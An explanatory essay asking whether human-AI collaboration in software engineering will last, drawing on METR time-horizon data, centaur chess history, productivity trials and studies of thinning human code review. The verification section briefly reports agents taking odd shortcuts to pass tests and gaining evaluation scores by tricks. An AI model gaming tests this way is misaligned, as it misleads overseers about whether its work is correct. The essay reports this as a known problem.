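# Human-AI collaboration in software engineering: a stable arrangement, or a phase before autonomous AI research?

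## The question and the two arguments

Human-AI collaboration in software engineering means building software with AI systems that write, test and change code. At first the AI system was a helper inside the programmer's editor. Increasingly it is an agent, which works through a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a command line. The programmer then supervises the agent by assigning work, answering its questions, checking its results and deciding what to do next.

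People in the field disagree about how long human-AI collaboration in software engineering will last. Some expect people to keep supervising for a long time, because somebody has to check the work, choose what is worth building and take responsibility for the outcome. Others think people are too slow to run large numbers of agents, and that the present arrangement is a short phase before software development, and eventually AI research, continues without them.

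### From single lines to several agents at once

Microsoft, which sells some of the tools involved, counts four patterns of working with AI in roughly four years. With GitHub Copilot, the AI suggested the next line or function and the programmer remained the author. Tools such as Cursor's Composer then let a programmer describe a whole feature in ordinary language and get back a full draft, so the job became editing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes on an entire task. The person writes a specification, and the agent plans the change across the codebase, edits the files, runs the tests and tries again when something breaks. The person then reviews the finished pull request, a proposed change to the code, before merging it. In the newest pattern, one person runs several agents in parallel on a shared list of work and looks mainly at the exceptions they report.

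Microsoft says software went first because an agent can compile code and run tests, then use the results to correct its own work with no person involved. It sensibly adds that not all work has to move through all four patterns. A vague task with no good measure of success still belongs with a person who writes it or edits it closely.

AI research is the obvious next place to use agents, because so much of it is software engineering. Researchers write training code, launch training runs on large clusters, watch the runs for faults and build the tests that score the resulting model. The laboratories also have good reasons to start with their own work, since they benefit directly from faster research and can use their strongest models before any customer does. Anthropic's recent gains came from models it has not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up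 its own development?* (2026). Booth (2026), in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that agents now finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but it still calls humans "a core part of the AI research loop".

People use "recursive self-improvement" in two senses. OpenAI means any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI, which already happens. In the full sense, AI systems develop better AI systems with no human involvement. Some forecasters expect that very soon. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. The reporter also notes that critics strongly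 dispute many of the premises, and that Anthropic redacted the most important data in the newest evidence, an assessment of the company by the research nonprofit METR.

### Stable or transitional

One can decide between the two views by comparing a person working with agents to the same agents working alone, on the same task and with the same budget, and repeating the comparison as models improve. The collaboration is stable if adding the person keeps improving the result. It is transitional if the person eventually adds nothing or makes the result worse. Chess players, who ran this comparison early, call a person paired with a chess program a centaur, whether or not the pair beats the program alone.

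This test depends on the difference in results with and without the person, and on whether that difference grows or shrinks over several generations of models. Several popular statistics don't measure this. The share of code written by AI, for example, could reach 100% while a person's choices about what to build still made the product much better. The fact that people are still in charge is not evidence against a transition either, since they would also be in charge during the early part of one.

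People might also stay but move to ever higher-level decisions. In Microsoft's four patterns so far, the person signed off on a line, then a feature, then a pull request, then a whole backlog. That history fits both views, since there may always be a higher level where a person adds something, or agents may eventually take over every level. The comparison has to concern the highest-level decisions people still make, because evidence about decisions they have already handed over won't settle which view is right. Stability in this sense doesn't guarantee jobs, because a stable collaboration could consist of one person improving the work of a hundred agents.

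### The coordination argument

Coordination is the part of supervision that keeps several workers consistent about who does what, who needs which information, and what state the work is in. The argument that human-AI collaboration is transitional starts with coordination because it depends largely on handling information quickly, and people are slow at this.

A person "in the loop" approves each step, which is tedious with one agent and unworkable with many. The consultancy Thoughtworks argues that engineers who insist on approving every change either slow the agents or end up "rubber-stamping" code they don't understand. The argument is based on Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics, the study of control in complex systems. The law holds that a controller can keep a system in check only if it can take on at least as many distinct states as the system can. Agents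 that produce code changes, design decisions and bug fixes at machine speed have far more variety than one person can match.

Thoughtworks proposes putting the person "on the loop", where they set the rules and step in only on exceptions. For example, a developer overseeing a testing agent sets up a dashboard that raises an alert when the success rate drops below 98%, instead of reading 200 logs a day. Every agent also reads written design principles before starting, so that the developer's standards apply across the whole codebase. This should raise the fan-out, the number of agents one person can keep usefully busy.

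People also carry information between agents. In a separate article on what it calls supervisory engineering, Thoughtworks describes one agent writing the frontend, another refactoring the backend interface and a third generating database migrations, while an engineer makes sure the pieces fit. Each agent may need what the others discover. The number of pairs that might have something to exchange grows from three with three agents to 45 with ten. If every exchange passes through a person, that person's reading speed limits the whole group.

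Supervisors also lose track of the work. Thoughtworks cites the Conant-Ashby theorem, by which every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Engineers who designed a set of agents start with such a model in their heads, but the code changes daily and the model becomes outdated. Thoughtworks recommends "go see", a habit from lean manufacturing, in which engineers occasionally return to the code itself.

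These remedies work against each other, which gives the coordination argument much of its force. A dashboard saves attention by hiding detail, but engineers need that detail to keep their understanding of the system current. Looking at the detail restores their understanding but uses up the attention the dashboard saved. This conflict gets worse as the agents work faster.

One can reply that coordination needn't go through a person. Agents can keep and read a shared record of the work, and in Microsoft's newest pattern they already collaborate with one another. That would fix the speed problem, but it would make coordination a job for agents and leave open whether the person had any other role.

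### Verification, judgement, accountability

Those who expect people to stay say yes, for three separate reasons. Each would give way under different conditions.

Verification means finding out whether a piece of work is correct and does what was wanted, by tests, proofs, measurement or reading. Thoughtworks says in its article on supervisory engineering that the new bottleneck is how fast engineers can verify code, now that agents produce it in seconds. Automatic tests catch only some errors. Agents sometimes take strange shortcuts to make a test pass, and code can pass every unit test while slowly degrading the system around it. METR has the same problem when it evaluates agents, so several human reviewers check the runs in which an agent may have gained its score by a trick. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested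 six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, although two of them lead its general index of AI capabilities.

Models can get better at checking code, however. Thoughtworks' own example of a well-run team has one agent write the code and another verify it independently. The dispute therefore depends on how independent that check is. If the checking agent tends to miss the same bugs as the writing agent, a person can still catch some of them, even if that person is worse at spotting bugs overall.

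Judgement, which researchers also call research taste, is choosing which problems and ideas are worth pursuing and deciding whether a result is good enough. One reason to expect models to lag here is how they are trained. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works well in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to appear, as with choosing a research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a test of judgement from METR's November update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

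The lag may not be permanent. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". METR has only a few judgement tasks, so nobody can yet say much about how fast the lag is shrinking.

Accountability means being the person or firm that must answer, legally or professionally, for what was done. Unlike the other two reasons, it doesn't depend on any weakness in the models, so it could still apply even if an agent checked and chose better than every human. Microsoft writes that "accountability doesn't scale with delegation", meaning that a person who hands a hundred tasks to agents must still answer for all of them. But someone who signs off on changes without understanding them doesn't improve the result, so accountability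 could keep people in place long after the collaboration had become transitional by the test above. The value of their presence would then depend on whether they could still verify anything.

### Amdahl's law

Both camps can put their case in one formula. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, a share h of it is work that stays human, and agents do the rest s times faster than before. The project now takes h + (1 − h)/s, which gives

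speed-up = 1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it can be sped up. If human work takes h = 20% of the original time and agents do the rest s = 10 times faster, the total time falls to 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. However large s becomes, the human work still takes 0.2 of the original time, so the speed-up never passes 5 times.

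For anyone who expects people to stay, this limits runaway progress. As long as a fifth of the work needs a person, even infinitely fast agents make the project only five times faster. But the faster agents get, the more a company gains by automating that fifth. At s = 10, full automation raises the speed-up from 3.6 to 10, a little under threefold. At s = 100, the increase is from 4.8 to 100, about twentyfold.

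The formula counts time and ignores quality. Someone who takes up a fifth of the schedule but stops the team from spending a month on a bad idea is worth the delay, and the collaboration is still stable. The formula also treats h as fixed, but h varies. If agents produce more code for the same project and people read all of it, h grows and the ceiling falls below five. If people supervise less closely, h shrinks. On whether human involvement is already slowing the work, The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic.

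### How long a task agents can finish alone

How far h can shrink depends partly on how long a task an agent can finish unaided. The standard measure is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and times their successful attempts, runs each agent six times on every task, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

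A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and varied on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance of success on each two-hour task. The tasks are also more self-contained and clearly specified than most work, and a program scores them.

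Models then became too capable for the tasks to measure them well. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more. In its February progress report METR (2026) called the enlarged set "nearly saturated". When a model solves nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Small choices in the analysis therefore began to matter. In March METR (2026) described how correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. Since May METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

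*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds much longer tasks so that it can measure more capable models. According to Faisal, who draws on reporting by The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles every 3.6 months. At this rate, models would finish month-long tasks in seven or eight months and year-long tasks in under two years. Measurements on the longer tasks are less certain, however, because most of the human completion times are estimates.

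ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to include the uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That is tolerable for a forecast, since a factor of 2.3 is only a little over four months of growth at the current rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying the horizon by the same factor does not always take the same improvement in AI. Tasks that take a person two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take thirty, so some of the early growth came easily, and going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

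A more serious objection concerns real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of agents. He puts the horizon at 80% success at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR bases task length on how long outsiders without context take. An expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster, which would still leave a gap of three or four times. If the whole gap were constant, even a 33-fold difference would amount to only five doublings, or about a year and a half of delay. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would mean that agents are improving more slowly on real research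 tasks than on METR's, and that adding a fixed delay would not correct for the difference.

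## Chess players paired with engines

Time horizons measure agents working alone, so they leave out what a person adds. Chess has the longest record of what people add to strong programs, and both sides of the argument about software cite it. In early 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that software is in its "centaur phase", the period when a person and a program together do better than either alone, and that this phase may be brief. Richard Marmorstein replied in a May 2026 post that the phase lasted for decades in chess.

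People now learning to program could build a career on working with AI if that phase lasts decades, but not if it lasts three years. Estimating its length from chess requires knowing how long the phase lasted there and whether software is enough like chess for the comparison to be useful.

### Freestyle tournaments

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a match where each had a PC running a chess program, or engine. Kasparov recalled in a 2010 essay that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. With computers they drew 3–3, which he attributed to the machine cancelling his advantage in calculating tactics. The match suggests that engines narrow the gap between players. It is little evidence of whether a player with an engine beats an engine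 alone, since no engine played alone.

Engines did play alone in 2005, when the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any mixture of people and computers. After the quarter-finals, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) offered the tentative conclusion that the strongest chess player on the planet was a grandmaster armed with a computer. Four days later two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the event. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they had US ratings of 1685 and 1398, and some of the grandmasters they faced were about 1,000 points stronger. On the Elo scale that chess players use, a player rated d points above an opponent should score

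1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game on average. With a 1,000-point gap, an unaided amateur could expect about one point in 300 games.

Cramton and Stephen used three ordinary computers and four commercial engines, and in the final they beat a grandmaster and his equally strong colleague 2.5–1.5. Kasparov credited their skill at "coaching" the computers to look very deeply into positions, which outweighed the grandmasters' understanding of chess and the greater computing power of other entrants, including the chess supercomputer Hydra. The winners' own account, *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, mentions that Stephen had a master's degree in statistics.

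A four-game final is weak evidence that process beats both talent and computing power, though people often retell this result as proof. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) gives a rating list from July 2007, after two more years of freestyle play, that ranks the amateurs' team 33rd at 2616. Among teams with at least 30 games, Rajlich led at 2740, and by the formula above a team with that rating would score about 67% against the amateurs. The amateurs still ranked above the English grandmaster Tony Kosten, who was 54th, so Kasparov had a point about process, but its advantage was smaller than the 2005 final suggested.

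Engines playing alone were also getting closer to matching human-engine teams. The second freestyle tournament, in 2006, used faster time limits, and four of its eight finalists were engines playing alone. A team driven by Hydra won. The organisers lengthened the games for the third tournament to give people more time for analysis. People need time to add anything, which is also the problem with supervising agents under the coordination argument.

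By the sixth tournament, in 2007, centaurs and unaided engines were closely matched. Mission Control, a 32-processor machine playing on its own, came first among 112 entrants in the main event. It finished sixth in the ten-player final, with four points from nine games, and centaurs took the top four places.

Its loss in the first round shows what people could still do. Engines of that time searched ahead to a limited depth and did not account for anything beyond it. A team led by Nick Carlin, an English IT expert, steered the game into a heavily analysed opening, then played a fairly new move that was missing from the machine's stored openings. The engine kept replying quickly. Three moves later, Carlin's team found a bishop move that worked only because of a sacrifice six moves further on, which the engine had not searched deeply enough to find. The engine resigned two moves later.

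But people were already taking part less. Carlin's team had let its engine play the first six rounds of the main event unaided. The centaur that finished fourth had human help in only two of its nine games in the final, one of them against Mission Control. In the terms used for AI agents, these people had moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

### Correspondence chess

If people need time to contribute, they should contribute most in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the rules allow engines. Everyone can also buy much the same engines, so if people still matter, better players should keep winning games. The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) lists the results of the world championship finals up to the 32nd, and *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) gives the results of the 33rd.

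| Final | Years | Games with a winner | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 63 of 85 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 68 of 120 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 62 of 136 | 54% |
| 21st | 2005–2008 | 33 of 105 | 69% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 35 of 136 | 74% |
| 27th | 2011–2014 | 16 of 136 | 88% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 9 of 136 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 17 of 136 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 10 of 136 | 93% |

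The timing of the rise in draws fits the spread of engines. In the essay *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a player who won a major correspondence event in 1996 recalls that the engines then on sale were too weak to affect play much. Draws became the majority in the final that began in 1999, and their share rose almost continuously for the next two decades.

Draws dominated the last two finals even more than the table suggests. In the 32nd, one competitor lost 13 of his 16 games, so at most four of the 120 games among the other players had a winner. In the 33rd, all ten wins resulted from the sudden death of a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov. The other sixteen players drew all 120 of their games against each other, and the ten with a win against Dronov shared the title.

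By about 2020, it hardly mattered which person was paired with the engine, unless that person played badly. Hardly anyone could beat a competent opponent. It is harder to tell from the draws whether people still added anything to the engine. Both sides in these games were centaurs, and if good play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts suspect, a slightly stronger player still only draws. A high draw rate is therefore consistent with people adding nothing, or with their adding a little to play that was already nearly perfect.

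Some evidence suggests that people mattered until fairly late. Dronov won the finals that ended in 2010, 2014 and 2018, against opponents who could also use engines. With about 17 players in each final, one player would be unlikely to win three of eight by luck alone.

### How long the phase lasted

Coey (2026) dates the centaur phase, when chess players paired with engines, from 2005 to around 2014. By 2013, the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see any major advantage for centaurs over engines playing alone. In 2017 an engine won a large freestyle tournament and the best centaur came third, although Kasparov said that year that a centaur with a good operator could still beat the strongest machine.

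The start is just as uncertain. Coey's date of 2005 is that of the first big tournament, but people could probably improve on engines well before then. In 2003 Kasparov, playing alone, still drew matches against two of the best PC programs, and a player that strong would almost certainly have been of some use as a partner. If the period runs from the León match of 1998 to Dronov's last title, it lasted twenty years.

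The phase therefore lasted somewhere between nine and twenty years, probably longer in slow games than in fast ones. Marmorstein's "decades" is at the generous end of this range, but he is right that the phase was not brief. The end date is uncertain because nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle it, which is to play the same engine on the same hardware with and without a human partner, year after year, until the partner no longer improved the results.

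### Experiments outside chess

Researchers have run that kind of comparison in other fields, though usually only once for each task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better. Combinations did better at creating content than at making decisions, where on average they did worse than the better of the two alone.

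Freestyle chess was an exception to that pattern. If the pattern held everywhere, a centaur phase would end as soon as the AI overtook the person. The engines of 2005 were far stronger than Cramton and Stephen, but the two amateurs still got more out of them than grandmasters did, probably because they focused on directing the engines' search. In most of the pooled experiments, a person looked at the AI's output and then made the final decision, which gives a weaker partner many chances to overrule a correct answer. A programmer who only accepts or rejects pull requests is like the people in those experiments, while one who decides what the agents should investigate is closer to Cramton and Stephen.

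Most of the experiments are too old to include agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the largest recent source of evidence on programmers, analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. When the person knew more about the subject, sessions succeeded more often and Claude did more work per instruction. On coding tasks, people in other occupations succeeded nearly as often as software engineers.

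That looks like a working centaur of the 2005 kind, in which skill at the craft itself counts for less than one would expect. But Anthropic's analysis doesn't include agents working alone on the same tasks for comparison. Experts may also bring tasks that are easier to finish or describe their tasks more precisely, and if a precise description is all they contribute, a better model might not need it.

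### Where software differs from chess

Coey's essay uses a simple model of a centaur phase in which output is Y = min(A, B), where A is work that AI can do and B is work that it cannot. When agents make A plentiful, output equals B, and the people who supply B become very valuable. Coey assumes that AI can't do B. In chess, B once included long-range planning and knowing where an engine's search fell short, but it shrank until little or nothing remained. For software, the question is whether some part of B would remain if agents became much stronger.

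Unclear requirements are the difference from chess most likely to prolong human-AI collaboration in software. Both chess players see the whole position, and the rules define winning, so a person has no information to add that the engine lacks. Software exists to satisfy people who often haven't said what they want, and better search does not reveal their unspoken wishes. The developer Laurie Voss, quoted in Willison (2026), assumes that the costs of writing, reviewing and operating code will all collapse. Voss argues that every new piece of software will still carry the cost of finding out what people want and defining it precisely.

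Hidden information doesn't guarantee people a permanent role. In 2010 Kasparov observed that poker programs were improving even though hidden cards and bluffing seemed to protect human players, and programs have since beaten leading professionals. Software is harder than poker because nobody has written down the payoff. But an agent could interview the customer, leaving the customer as the only person in the process.

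Software also has no equivalent of the draw in chess. Two nearly perfect chess players can do no better than draw, so a small human contribution doesn't show in the results. A program can nearly always be made more useful or cheaper to run, so a person's small improvements still make a difference. This too should lengthen the phase of human-AI collaboration, at least until agents make the same improvements.

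A chess engine's developers learn within hours whether a change made it stronger, while a poor design decision in software may take a year to cause trouble. This delay slows the training of agents, which helps keep people useful, but the person who approved the design must also wait that long to learn it was wrong. The delay prolongs the phase of human-AI collaboration only where people foresee such failures better than agents do. Elsewhere, it mainly makes it harder to notice that the phase has ended.

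Accountability can keep people in place after the phase ends, though it does not lengthen the phase, and correspondence chess has already reached something like that state. Its federation still awards titles to people, and Tani reports that 1,086 players entered its 2024 tournaments for earning them, 6% more than the year before. Interest may be fading at the very top, because the organisers could not find 17 qualified players willing to enter the 34th final and started it with 15.

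The difference in investment also favours Amodei's position. After Deep Blue's victory IBM shut the project down, and Kasparov writes that other chess computing projects around the world lost their sponsors too. Small teams and individual programmers did much of the work that followed, such as Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka and led the team that won the 2007 final. Anthropic and OpenAI are racing to automate their own research. If human help stops being useful once agents reach a certain level of ability, much larger investment should bring that point sooner. The nine to twenty years this took in chess are therefore weak evidence that it will take as long in software, and Marmorstein's case would be stronger if it rested on unclear requirements instead of the chess timeline.

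## Developers whose output outran review

METR ran a software version of the experiment missing from chess, but its trials compared programmers working with and without AI. They therefore measure what AI adds to a programmer and don't show what the programmer adds to the AI.

In the first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years. METR then randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Most used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. According to Davison's IBM article *Does AI really make coding faster?*, the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster. The slowdown is a dated result because those models are several generations old, but the developers' mistaken belief is still a reason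 for caution, since many claims about productivity with agents depend on developers' self-reports.

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust the result. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newly recruited developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

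The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and the trial required them to do so on about half their tasks. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Holding back such tasks removes the largest time savings from the data, so the measured speed-up is probably too low. One developer didn't complete any of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made people less willing to take part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

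This problem gets worse as the tools improve, because the developers who gain most from AI have the strongest reason to stay out of randomized trials. Records of ordinary work avoid the problem, but AI use in them isn't randomly assigned.

### A company that asked for twice the output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. They cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month.

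The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not account for all of that increase. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting an AI tool, using the developer's colleagues who hadn't adopted one to estimate what would have happened anyway. Because people adopted at different times, this design can separate the effect of the tools from changes that affected everyone in the same month.

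Output was flat before adoption and rose by about 12% immediately afterward. It kept rising as developers used AI more, reaching about 1.46 times its pre-adoption level at April 2026 usage. The rest of the doubling came from company-wide changes, which could include some of AI's effect because nearly everyone was using it more by then. Two stricter methods put the average gain at 14% and 18%, though the second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. He et al. argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. AI fairly clearly raised output, but the size of the gain is much less certain.

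The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the gain probably did not come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces, as a target based on pull requests encourages. Longer hours explain at most about a fifth of the gain. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

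He and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound because few companies have conditions as favourable as the one they studied, which was young, put no cap on spending for AI tools and had many new codebases. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance, so a bank with thirty-year-old systems should expect a smaller gain than this company had.

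### How the company kept up

More people were also contributing code, so the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The company responded mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests that got an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Throughout the period, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment.

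These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests was growing. If 11% had no human review before and 32% of 3.1 times as many had none afterwards, the number without human review grew about ninefold. The number with a written human comment grew about 1.7 times, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. If the company had required people to comment on the same 39% as before, it could have handled only about 1.7 times the old volume without extra effort from its reviewers.

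Review also took longer. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Across the company, the 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge for merged pull requests rose to about 66 hours in 2025, then fell because fewer pull requests went through careful human review. For those that did, it peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

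Other projects also show thinner human review, though less uniformly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and that rate has barely changed since early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. For people running fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. It was only about 50% for the same people in early 2024, before agents were common, so their work was already getting less review.

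*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Newcomers' contributions were merged faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members. If reviewers gave riskier contributions more attention, one would expect the opposite. Some small projects may have no one else to review the code, so these figures don't show that every project has dropped a check it used to make.

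### What flat revert rates can reveal

The company's quality figures barely changed while people were checking less. It merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%. He and colleagues treat that as essentially flat, and they point out that the merge rate is a weak measure of quality once the standard for merging has changed. Their stronger evidence is the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, known as reverts. That share fell slightly overall, and it did not rise for individual developers after they adopted AI.

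A revert happens only if someone notices the fault and decides to undo the change. By April 2026 about 90% of new pull requests were AI-authored, and most of that code had been running for only a few months, too short a time for most poor design decisions to cause trouble.

Another problem is that the share of pull requests that are reverts can fall while the number of reverts rises. Each developer's reverts grew 1.4 times, by He and colleagues' estimate, while all their pull requests grew 1.8 times. Customers who run into faults are affected by the number. The comparison of individual pull requests is weaker still. AI-authored pull requests were about seven percentage points less likely to be reverts, but that measures how often AI undoes a change, not how often someone has to undo AI's changes.

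Developers may also repair a fault instead of reverting the change, especially now that agents make repairs easier. Bug-fix pull requests grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones, so they checked whether developers opened a fix in the same repository within a week of merging AI-authored work. Developers did so 5.3 percentage points more often than after other work. But they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, and the difference between the two increases was well within chance, which suggests that people using AI were busier.

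Together, these checks are decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they would probably miss the gradual decline one would expect if people slowly stopped understanding their own code.

### Where the gain disappears

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the gain beyond pull requests, which are an intermediate product, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, which avoids comparing adopters with undetected AI users. They measured activity at six stages of production for adopters of autocomplete, of agents that work alongside developers, and of agents that work alone.

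| Stage | Output relative to matched developers |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The largest drop, from lines to files, probably matters least. Agents write a lot of code, and extra lines in the same file don't necessarily make a program more useful. The next largest drop is from pull requests to projects, where the gain falls from 2.5 times to 1.5 times. But a developer who makes more improvements to the same project adds pull requests without adding a project, so some real output may not show up in the project count. A release can also contain more changes than before, so the 30% increase in releases understates the gain to some extent, though it is still far below the 180% increase in commits.

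Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of the share of work that stayed human. If agents speed up their part of the work 2.8 times, as with commits, and releases rise 1.3 times, then the unassisted share h solves 1/(h + (1 − h)/2.8) = 1.3, which makes h about 64%. Using the speedup in lines of code instead gives an h of about 76%. Even infinitely fast agents would then raise releases to only 1.3 to 1.6 times the old level. To double releases, a firm would have to reduce the human share to below half.

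Demirer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with new effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. A value below 1 means that extra code is of limited use without extra effort at later stages. Suppose that 1% more input from the previous stage initially raises a stage's output by 0.5%. At the estimated elasticity, an unlimited supply of that input would raise the stage's output by only 26% if its effort stayed the same.

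The model can't show how long people will be needed, however, because Demirer and colleagues assume that people must review the AI's work. When a stage is only partly automated, the AI's usable output there is min(a, φh), where a is what the AI produces, h is now the time people spend reviewing it, and φ is how much AI work people can review per unit of time. With no review, the usable output is zero. The estimate of 0.25 also describes the tools of 2022 to 2026. If better agents need less checking, φ rises, and if AI output needs no review at all, the person drops out of that stage.

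Most company software isn't on public GitHub. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies it using records from 718 firms. After a firm adopted agents, its pull requests rose 23%. Completed tasks in its issue tracker, which records work once it is in use, rose slightly, but the increase could be chance, and the estimates rule out one above 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the shortfall to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

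The last loss comes after release, when new apps have to find users. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps on four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps generally rose from mid-2025, sharply on Apple's store but hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, didn't rise on any of the four, and more of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be low quality, or people may need time to discover them.

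### A lasting need or a queue

These results could mean that people will have to review code for a long time, or that firms will clear the review backlog by giving the work to AI. Chen and Stratton's firms are the better evidence for a lasting need. Reviewers who send back more changes are presumably finding faults in them, so their involvement improves the result. AI-authored pull requests in He and colleagues' study received more human comments but no extra rounds of revision, which is weaker support.

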